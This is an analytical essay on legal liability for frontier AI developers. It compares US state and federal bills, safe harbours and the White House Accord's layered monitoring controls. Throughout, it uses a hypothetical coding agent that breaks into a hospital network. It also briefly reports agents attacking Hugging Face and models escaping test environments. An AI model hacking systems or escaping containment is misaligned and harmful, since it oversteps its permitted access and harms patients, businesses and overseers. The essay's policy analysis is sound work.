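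The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that rule much as German courts apply permissible risk. The governor then negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315, which the Daily Herald reports is modelled on the other two, adds a yearly audit by an outside auditor. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has obeyed the law and followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

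How much these laws require will also depend on the officials who carry them out. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

**Developers' own frameworks.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a policy that lists dangerous capabilities, such as substantially helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it has one. These thresholds are based on what a model can do and set no limit on the probability of a disaster once the safeguards are in place. A company can also rewrite its own policy. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one careless company could cause another to lower its standards.

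**The White House Accord.** On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and tries to stop them from entering other people's systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, independent board members oversee everyone involved.

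The Accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. An auditor can confirm that a company's monitoring works as described, but cannot determine that the remaining risk is too high without a limit to compare it with.

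| Source | Does it set an acceptable level of risk? | Who judges whether the risk is low enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | No, but signatories must set one | The developer, under the Commission's supervision |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | The developer; an auditor checks compliance |
| Developers' frameworks | Only thresholds of capability | The developer |
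| White House Accord | No | The developer; an auditor checks its controls |

A developer could therefore follow every one of these documents and still not know whether a 0.4% chance of disrupting a hospital network is acceptable. Procedures have some value as a standard of care, because a court can easily establish that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, and that may be enough to show carelessness. Procedures are much less useful to a claimant who complains that the company followed them and released a dangerous model anyway.

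### Should the industry write its own duty?

The Accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls this industry self-regulation and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only a start. If courts use the standards from these meetings as evidence of due care, six companies will largely have written the legal duty that juries apply to them.

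Letting the companies agree on the required precautions could go wrong even if they meant well. Each knows which precautions it already takes and which would delay its next model, and they would most easily agree on what they all already do. Critics saw a similar problem in October 2026, when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill in Congress and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

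Leaving the companies out would cause a different problem, since most of the expertise is inside them. When California considered a seven-member commission to set AI safety standards, the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every field that uses AI. Some developers also ask for stricter rules than they now face. The California Assembly committee quotes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei called for rules modelled on aircraft regulation. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would have to test the most powerful models, and any that fell short of high safety standards could not be released.

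The British division of work is a reasonable compromise. Companies supply the technical knowledge, and a public body decides how much risk other people have to accept. That decision is not mainly technical. An engineer can estimate the chance that an agent will disrupt a hospital, but has no special authority to decide that patients should accept that risk.

### Evidence of care or a complete defence

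Compliance with a standard can help a developer to different degrees. The jury may weigh it alongside the other evidence. It may create a presumption that the developer was careful, which the claimant can rebut. Or it may be a complete defence, so that the claimant loses even after proving that the developer was careless.

American tort law generally treats compliance as evidence of reasonable care. Under the Third Restatement, a defendant that obeyed a safety statute can still be negligent if a careful person would have done more, because statutes tend to set a minimum. Breaking such a statute without an excuse is normally negligence in itself. German law takes a similar view, as the zinc-spray case showed.

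Compliance can be a complete defence, but usually only where officials have closely reviewed the product or activity. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients cannot use state tort law to challenge the safety of a medical device that has passed the strictest federal review, except for breaches of the federal requirements. The Court noted that officials spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. They decided whether each device's likely health benefits outweighed its risks. No American agency makes that decision for frontier models. A law that made compliance with SB 53 or the Accord a complete defence would therefore protect developers without the official review that such a defence usually requires.

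Three recent bills proposed something like this. Each would have created a safe harbour, a rule that protects a defendant who has met certain conditions. Other bills would make developers easier to sue.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* in June of that year. It concerns AI products that "learned professionals", meaning people with a licence such as doctors and lawyers, use in serving their clients. A developer would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors if it met these conditions:

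- It publishes a model card before deployment, which describes the training data, tests, intended uses and limitations.
- It publishes the model specification, meaning the system prompt and the other instructions that shape the model's behaviour. It may remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each removal in writing.
- It gives professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and the ways it fails.
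- It updates these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way in which the product fails.

The immunity would override state law. It would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation or anything outside professional use. A developer that missed the 30-day deadline would lose its immunity only if the delay caused the harm.

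The bill defines an error partly as a false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. Like the German doctrine, it would therefore permit known risks, but it would require much less of developers in return. A developer that discovered that its medical model sometimes recommended a dangerous dose would have to record this within a month, but the conditions would not require it to correct the fault. A court convicted the directors in the leather-spray case, who similarly chose to improve their warnings instead of recalling the product. A developer that left a serious fault in place might eventually count as reckless, but recklessness is difficult to prove.

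In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, the Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis (2025) denied that her AI bill created blanket immunity and stressed that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. This division of responsibility is sensible when a doctor can check the model's suggestion, but less so as models become better than their users at the task, because a doctor may then have no good way to spot a mistake.

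The bill has no co-sponsors and has seen no action since its introduction, according to AIP's tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025). It will lapse when the new Congress takes over in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Even if it became law, it would rarely apply to the coding agent, because most programmers have no professional licence.

### Illinois SB 3444

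The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would protect developers against claims for the largest disasters. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable" for a critical harm, which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. The harm must occur because the model either caused or materially enabled the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or did something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it.

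The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a safety protocol and followed it before the release, and must publish a report on its test results when it releases the model. The protocol summarises how the developer tests for critical harms, what thresholds it uses, which safeguards it applies and how it secures unreleased models. The developer can remove trade secrets and other proprietary information from both documents.

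None of these conditions requires the protocol to be any good. A developer must describe its safeguards, but the bill sets no minimum for them and gives no official the job of judging whether they are adequate. There are also ways around some of the paperwork:

- A developer with a similar protocol would count as complying if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models.
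- It could also sign an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models. The models would not have to pass.
- It would not need a new protocol or report for a model that it did not reasonably expect to differ much from one it had already evaluated.

Suppose the coding agent breaks into a hospital network on its own and kills 100 patients. If the developer has met the conditions, the families cannot recover anything from it, even if they prove that it carelessly left out safeguard A. If 99 patients had died instead and no one else had been seriously hurt, ordinary law would have applied, and the developer might have had to pay for all 99 deaths. It is hard to think of a moral principle that justifies this difference. A cap on the total payment would protect a company from ruin while still giving the victims of the worst disasters some compensation.

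The shield would also weaken the incentive to install A. If it covered the whole loss, only the exception for recklessness would give the developer a legal reason to spend $5 million a year on the safeguard. A developer that had measured the 1% risk and ignored a cheap safeguard might well be reckless, so a developer would have a better defence if it had tested less.

The bill requires very little of a developer after it releases a model. The protocol has to describe how the developer will monitor a model it runs itself, but the shield depends on whether the developer followed the protocol before the release. Under German law, a developer that stopped monitoring for danger would lose the benefit of permissible risk. The Illinois bill also covers "liability" without distinguishing criminal from civil, so it might protect a developer against a charge of criminal negligence as well as a claim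 for compensation.

OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it, and Fortune (2026) quotes an Anthropic official who called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444*, shows that the Senate sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills on 22 May 2026. Both companies backed SB 315, the law with yearly audits, which the legislature passed the same month.

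### California SB 813

California's bill was originally the most ambitious of the three, but it became law without a liability shield. The original version would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a product was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would have had a complete defence against any claim except one of intentional misconduct.

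This version would at least have required an outside certifier to verify that developers took "heightened care" and followed best practices against dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. The certifier could withdraw a certificate from a product that fell short, and the attorney general could revoke the designation of a certifier whose methods had become obsolete.

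The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, strongly criticizes the shield. In its main example, a company buys a certified system for self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. One kills a pedestrian, and the family cannot hold the developer or the company liable because neither intended the death. The analysis adds that companies using certified products would have a reason not to examine those products, since knowing about a danger could only hurt the companies in court.

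It also doubts the certifiers, which would compete for customers and could most easily attract developers by asking less of them. The attorney general could not modify a certifier's plan, and each certifier would audit its own independence. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself.

The proposal's supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals, including academics who thought independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency. Consumer lawyers and child-safety groups objected to the immunity. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which represent businesses, objected to vague criteria such as "heightened care" and to the industry's small role. So the companies that could have gained immunity did not necessarily want it if someone else set the standard.

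In response, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes that version. The presumption would have changed less than it seems to, because a claimant in a negligence case must already prove that the developer was careless, and any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could defeat it. It would have mattered mostly when the claimant had little evidence beyond the accident itself, as in Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. It would not have helped a developer against a strict liability claim.

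By July 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption either, and most of the remaining opposition came from business groups. The governor signed the final version on 9 September. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations may charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. No developer has to hire one. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January.

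If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer is also not liable merely for failing to meet one of the standards. This is roughly the ordinary tort rule on compliance, which California reached after a year and a half of argument.

### Is a safe harbour worth having?

Supporters of safe harbours argue first that they give developers legal certainty. A developer that installs safeguard A cannot know whether a jury, after a disaster, will decide that it needed B as well. Suppose the developer thinks it would lose such a case, and have to pay the full $2 billion, with probability *p*. Its expected damages are *p* × $8 million a year, compared with a profit of $5 million. It will abandon the release if *p* is above 62.5%, even if A is all that reasonable care requires. A law that declared A sufficient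 in advance would remove that uncertainty, which would be a real gain if the agent had large external benefits.

The bills would provide less certainty than this. The RISE Act requires a model card to be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's competitors, and the Illinois bill has exceptions that depend on what a developer could reasonably foresee. Lawyers would argue about these conditions instead of about reasonable care. A precise technical standard would provide more certainty, but nobody yet knows how to write one that stays adequate for several generations of models.

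A better argument for a safe harbour is that it can reward disclosure, whereas negligence law gives developers some reason to keep quiet about dangers. VentureBeat describes the RISE Act as requiring developers who want legal peace to open the black box. Enforcement might also be effective, since every injured client's lawyer would look for omissions in the model card. But the exchange is optional, so a developer with an embarrassing specification could keep it secret and accept ordinary liability. The developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to do so. Legislatures can also require disclosure without limiting victims' claims, as California does under SB 53, which makes large developers publish their frameworks but doesn't offer them immunity.

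Another argument for a shield is that a standard fixed beforehand protects a developer that made a reasonable decision but was unlucky from being judged in hindsight. This is the best reason to give weight to compliance, especially in criminal prosecutions and claims for punitive damages. It is less persuasive for ordinary compensation, because an unlucky developer can usually spread the loss more easily than an unlucky hospital can.

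The case against a complete defence rests mainly on how little is known about whether the standards work. Regulators can check a rule about machine guards against decades of injuries, but no comparable record shows that publishing a safety framework, or hiring an auditor to check it, makes a catastrophe less likely. A complete defence would also give a developer less reason to go beyond the standard when its own researchers, who are often the first to know, found a new danger. If compliance is only evidence in the developer's favour, a court can consider whether the standard is out of date, which a complete defence would prevent until the legislature acted.

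Protecting developers from liability would also leave some injured people without compensation. Under the RISE Act, a patient could still sue the doctor and might recover money if the doctor was careless and insured, but would recover nothing if the doctor had reasonably trusted a model that was wrong. The original SB 813 would have blocked claims against both the developer and the company using its product. Under SB 3444, the families of a hundred dead patients might be able to sue only a bankrupt customer or a criminal nobody could identify. Unlike American vaccine law, none of the three bills included a fund or compulsory insurance to replace the claims it would have taken away.

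## What would the proposed bills on developer liability do?

The RISE Act, SB 3444 and the first version of SB 813 would have made it harder to win money from a developer. Other proposals would make it easier, and differ mainly in what the victim would have to prove: that the developer was careless, that the model was defective, that the model did something wrongful, or only that it caused the harm.

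### Liability instead of new rules

The Trump administration favours suing developers, at least in principle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Trump also wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of control. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

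Taken literally, Bessent's statement describes strict liability, which goes further than the law he was defending. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to frontier developers in the United States.

Several legal experts doubt that existing law is enough. Stanciuc reports that Weil fears an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that the victim could hold nobody liable under current law. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the law has not settled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger from agents.

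Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, has more confidence in the courts. He told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the common law is flexible enough for new technology. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he thought state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could support civil cases. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he meant this for serious injuries and deaths connected with a cyber incident. The two positions are compatible because existing law can hold a careless developer liable but often not a careful one.

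### A duty of care

California nearly created a special duty of care for frontier developers in 2024, when its legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

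This would have preserved most of permissible risk. A developer could have defended itself by showing that its precautions were adequate and that the remaining risk was reasonable, and the model's benefits could have counted in judging whether it was. A court assessing the developer's care would have considered how its safety protocol compared with those of developers of similar models. The comparison would not have been conclusive, so a developer could have matched its competitors and still been held liable.

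Only the state's attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking these rules. A hospital would still have had to bring an ordinary tort claim, though it might have used the breach as evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost rather than by how dangerous their uses were, and that it might give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. This is a fair criticism of the bill's scope, but not an argument against a duty of care itself.

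Two years later, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a federal bill, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

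A duty to pursue a goal may demand less than a duty to take reasonable care, because a developer could sincerely try to prevent a catastrophe but go about it carelessly. The duty's effect would depend largely on the final wording and on whether victims or only the government could sue for a breach.

The power to block releases would also affect liability. If officials had examined a model and allowed its release, the developer would probably argue that they had accepted the residual risk. Makers of medical devices won a similar argument in *Riegel*, but only because federal officials had reviewed each device closely. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating in the law whether a decision not to block a model limits claims by people the model later injures.

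### A defective product

#### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced their bill in September 2025. Hawley compared AI with a toy car: if the toy breaks and injures a child, the parents can sue its maker (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) carries his statement). Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a claimant could win against a developer by proving that one of these things caused the harm:

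- The developer did not take reasonable care over the design.
- It did not take reasonable care over its instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition when the developer sold or distributed it.

The idea of permissible risk still applies almost in full to claims about careless design. The claimant must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that the system was not reasonably safe without it. A court can excuse the claimant from naming an alternative only if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". In a claim about warnings, the claimant must prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under the European directive, by contrast, the manufacturer must prove that nobody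 could have discovered the defect.

A claim about a defective condition is different because the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care", a phrase from the Second Restatement's rule on products liability. The bill does not define "unreasonably dangerous", so courts would probably turn to the case law on that rule, including the consumer-expectations test and perhaps comment k, which protects some useful products that nobody can make safe. The social benefit of a developer's product could then still help its defense.

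The bill also leaves unclear when a claimant must show an alternative design. It states that requirement for claims of careless design but not for claims of a defective condition. If claimants can avoid the requirement by alleging a defective condition, few will try to prove carelessness. A court might instead read the requirement into both kinds of claim, which would make the bill's strict liability much weaker than it looks.

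Several definitions would help victims. "Design" includes the choice of training data, the testing, and the model's unexpected skills and behaviours. This answers much of Ramakrishnan's objection that engineers do not plan most of what a model does. "Harm" includes financial loss, damage to reputation and serious distress, so a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent could sue. A court may also infer a defect when an accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

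Developers that publish weights would get little protection. Under the defective-condition rule, they would not be liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification. But a modification counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it, and any developer that publishes weights should anticipate that people will remove the safeguards.

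The bill still has two gaps. The tests for an alternative design and for a defective condition apply at the time of sale or distribution, so they fit poorly with a model that hacks someone during internal testing. Also, a hospital owned by a company might not be able to sue in its own name, because the section on who may sue lists attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies. Elsewhere, however, the bill counts companies as possible claimants, and one heading mentions harm to businesses.

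If the developer is insolvent, the victim could claim from the deployer instead, to the same extent. This helps victims, but it could heavily burden a small business that bought an agent from a failing developer. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the new rules would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm. Applying the rules to earlier harm might compensate existing victims, but it could not make past releases safer.

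Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a draft she released in March 2026, would allow similar legal claims. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, with the same exception for manifestly unreasonable designs. The draft would also fine advanced developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in federal evaluations.

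#### The Future of Life Institute's product bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for state legislatures. It keeps each state's existing tests for a defect but classifies every frontier model as a product, even if customers use it only as an online service. In a state that adopted it, OpenAI could no longer argue that ChatGPT is a service and therefore outside products liability.

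When deciding whether a model was defective, a court would also have to consider whether people could realistically have stopped it in time. It would look at the developer's safety and security measures, and at whether testing before release was reasonably thorough and independent. Most of these factors concern the developer's precautions, so evidence of care would still help the developer but would not by itself rule out liability.

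The court must also take the state of the art into account, but a developer that matched it could still lose if its model fell short of the practices in the bill. Following regulations or voluntary standards would not by itself defeat a claim either. The bill does not list social benefit as a factor, but social benefit would still matter in a state such as California, where jurors may weigh a design's benefits against its risks.

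The bill's rules on evidence may matter as much as its definition of a product. For at least six years, a developer would have to keep its test results, incident reports, and records of any decision to release a model despite a known risk. If the developer could not produce these records, the court could draw a conclusion against it. A developer would therefore gain less by choosing not to test.

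In the hospital example, the developer would have to keep the calculation that led it to accept a 0.4% chance of disruption. The patients' lawyers would show it to the jury, but it could also help the defence by proving that the developer had looked for the danger and paid for a safeguard against it.

### Conduct that would be wrongful in a human

Rhode Island's S0358 would let people who were not using a model sue its developer if the model did something that would count as negligence or an intentional tort if a human did it. In June 2025, when the bill was before a state senate committee, Kevin Frazier noted in AI Frontiers that a developer could be liable even if it had taken considerable care.

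Under this bill, the developer's liability would depend on the model's behaviour, whatever precautions the developer had taken. Suppose the coding agent makes a change that any competent programmer would have made, and the hospital's old computers crash. The developer would owe nothing, because a careful human who made the same change would not have been negligent. The hospital would still bear some risk, but only from acceptable behaviour by the agent. If the agent broke into the network, the developer would have to pay, however useful the agent was and however advanced its safeguards.

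Some torts require a particular state of mind, which is hard to establish for a model. The bill would presume that the model had it, and the developer could try to prove otherwise. For example, a bystander deceived by an AI agent would not have to show that the agent had lied rather than made a mistake. This is practical, because courts might otherwise argue about the question for years. But developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular sentence, so they could have to pay for a lie when the model had only made a mistake.

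California has enacted a much narrower rule. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, blame another person or show that it took reasonable care. The law therefore does not change what counts as permissible risk.

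AB 316 may change few verdicts. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had relied on its model's unpredictability, and a developer could still use much the same facts to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The law is more useful against the argument that an AI agent was an independent wrongdoer whose act broke the link between the developer's carelessness and the harm, as a human criminal's act sometimes can. The Future of Life Institute's product bill would also bar the defence that a model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

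### Liability without fault or a defect

The Future of Life Institute published a separate model bill in July 2026 that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The victim would have to prove only that the model caused it. The bill applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Harm counts as catastrophic if it reaches any of these levels, in one event or over any twelve months:

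- 100 deaths
- 500 serious injuries
- a significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- $1 billion of property damage

Under the Institute's proposal, a developer could not defend against a claim for such harm by arguing that the risk was permissible. Reasonable care, social benefit and the state of the art would all be irrelevant. SB 3444 in Illinois uses the same figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion, but for harm on that scale it would exempt a developer that met its conditions from liability, while the Institute's proposal would impose it.

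Any threshold of this kind produces odd results for damage close to it. If the agent, with safeguard A, destroyed $990 million of property but caused none of the other listed harms, negligence law would apply and the developer would probably owe nothing. Another $10 million of damage would make it liable for the full $1 billion. This would give the developer a strong reason to limit an accident that had already begun, which is useful, but also a reason to dispute every item of damage.

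Because the rule adds up harm over twelve months, it could cover much more than sudden disasters. If families proved that a chatbot had caused 100 suicides in a year, they might not need to show that it was defective. The Institute's examples are a biological weapon and crippled infrastructure, so a legislature adopting the bill should decide whether it also wants to cover many separate deaths.

A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or an altered version caused. But the rule cannot help a hospital that does not know which model caused an attack on it, so publishing could still be profitable if victims could seldom trace a disruption to the model.

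The five-year limit seems sensible for dangerous skills that soon become common, because an old model adds little once attackers have better ones. It is harder to justify for a slow project, such as developing a pathogen, where the harm might come long after someone used the model.

The Institute says a single failure could cause losses too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. Most developers could not absorb them either, but the Institute's list of key provisions includes no compulsory insurance or public fund. A developer that expected a catastrophe to bankrupt it would therefore have less reason to pay for safeguards under this bill than under negligence law, as Ramakrishnan's examples showed.

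**The CLAIM Act.** Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October 2026 (Targeted News Service). Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, a developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. A bystander such as the hospital would benefit most, since it has no contract with the developer and cannot protect itself by choosing another product. If the draft works like other strict liability rules, the developer also could not use the agent's benefits as a defence.

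### Hacking by agents

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is hard to apply to agents that act on their own. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must prove a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No employee told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who formerly ran a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not rely on the present law to bring charges over such hacks.

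This result is uncomfortable because, as Ohm told the senators, the reports on the OpenAI incidents would read like a criminal indictment containing a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, thinks knowledge may become easier to prove. He told Johnson that the first company could say it had not known its models might do this, but that after several incidents no company can. His argument resembles the leather-spray case, where negligence became intent once injuries were reported, but the directors in that case kept selling the product. A developer that has repaired its test environment after one escape knows that another is possible, but not that one will happen. Kajunju's argument is much stronger against a developer that changed nothing after an escape.

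Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, want to amend the law. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would create both criminal and civil liability. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, it has separate standards for two groups:

- **Operators** would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
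- **Developers** would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it.

The rule for developers is the closest of all these proposals to permissible risk in criminal law. A developer may release an agent that it knows can hack, as long as its safeguards are reasonable. What counts as reasonable would presumably depend on how useful the agent is and which safeguards exist, so social benefit and the state of the art would still matter.

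The standard of fault is less certain. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan as liability for "reckless design", which would require the developer to have ignored a known danger. The phrase "should have known", in the Taiwanese account, would cover ordinary carelessness. The difference matters because the bill could send executives to prison. Under the Model Penal Code, even criminal negligence requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. German law punishes ordinary carelessness for some offences, such as negligent injury and killing, but not for computer sabotage. If the Taiwanese account is right, the senators' bill would be stricter than German law for a hack that hurt nobody.

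The bill would most clearly affect tests like Anthropic's. A company that tests a model's hacking skills knows the model may be able to hack, so the only remaining question would be whether the safeguards were reasonable. Nobody would have to prove that an employee intended the intrusion or that the company had sold the model. Anthropic might struggle to defend safeguards that had left its models connected to the internet.

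Ordinary carelessness is an appropriate standard for making a developer pay for damage, but a doubtful one for imprisonment, particularly while developers are still learning how to contain their models. A recklessness standard would still cover an executive who read a report of an earlier escape and then approved another test without better isolation.

### The hospital example

Suppose a developer has installed safeguard A but not safeguard B, and its agent breaks into a hospital network on its own, causes a $2 billion loss and leaves several patients dead. Hawley gave nearly the same example at the September hearing, of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room. The table shows which arguments the developer could still use.

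| Proposal | Reasonable care | Social benefit | State of the art | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | Relevant | The hospital has no claim under the bill; the state could sue if A was not enough |
| Senate talks | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on who may sue |
| AI LEAD Act, careless design | Yes | Yes | Yes | The claim probably fails |
| AI LEAD Act, defective condition | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Patients may win; the hospital may be unable to sue |
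| Institute's product bill | Helps, but not decisive | Depends on the state | Helps, but not decisive | Could go either way |
| Rhode Island S0358 | No | No | No | The hospital wins, because a human intruder would have committed a tort |
| AB 316 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A negligence claim probably fails, as before |
| Institute's strict liability bill | No | No | No | The hospital wins |
| CLAIM Act | No | Probably not | Probably not | The hospital probably wins |
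| AI Agent Accountability Act | Yes | Probably | Probably | Depends on whether A alone was reasonable |

If the developer had also left out precaution A, it would have been careless, and the victims would have a good argument under almost every proposal that lets them sue. The bills differ mainly in how they treat the $8 million of expected annual loss that remains with A in place.

Under the Institute's strict liability bill, the hospital would not have to show 100 deaths, because a shutdown of its network would probably count as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It might not be able to rely on property damage, since much of the $2 billion might be lost income. If the agent disrupted only one small clinic, the bill might not apply, whereas S0358 covers injuries of any size.

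None of these results guarantees that victims will collect damages. S0358 and the CLAIM Act would help more victims of ordinary accidents win their cases, but compensating victims of the largest accidents would still require insurance or a public fund.

### What has become law, and could Congress block the states?

AB 316 is the only measure in the table that is in force. Congress had passed none of the federal proposals by early December 2026, and their sponsors will have to start again when the new Congress begins in January. The CLAIM Act and Blackburn's bill were only discussion drafts. In early October, LaCasse wrote that Hawley and Murphy planned to introduce their bill, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they already had.

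Hawley also has to persuade his own party. At the hearing, most of his fellow Republicans on the subcommittee stressed the need to keep up with China, according to Roll Call. Democrats have offered other plans. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the day Trahan released her draft.

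States could act without waiting for Congress, but a draft bill that Trahan helped write might stop them. She and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, ArcaMax reports. In return, large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). Audits and fines may prevent some accidents, but they do not compensate a victim such as the hospital.

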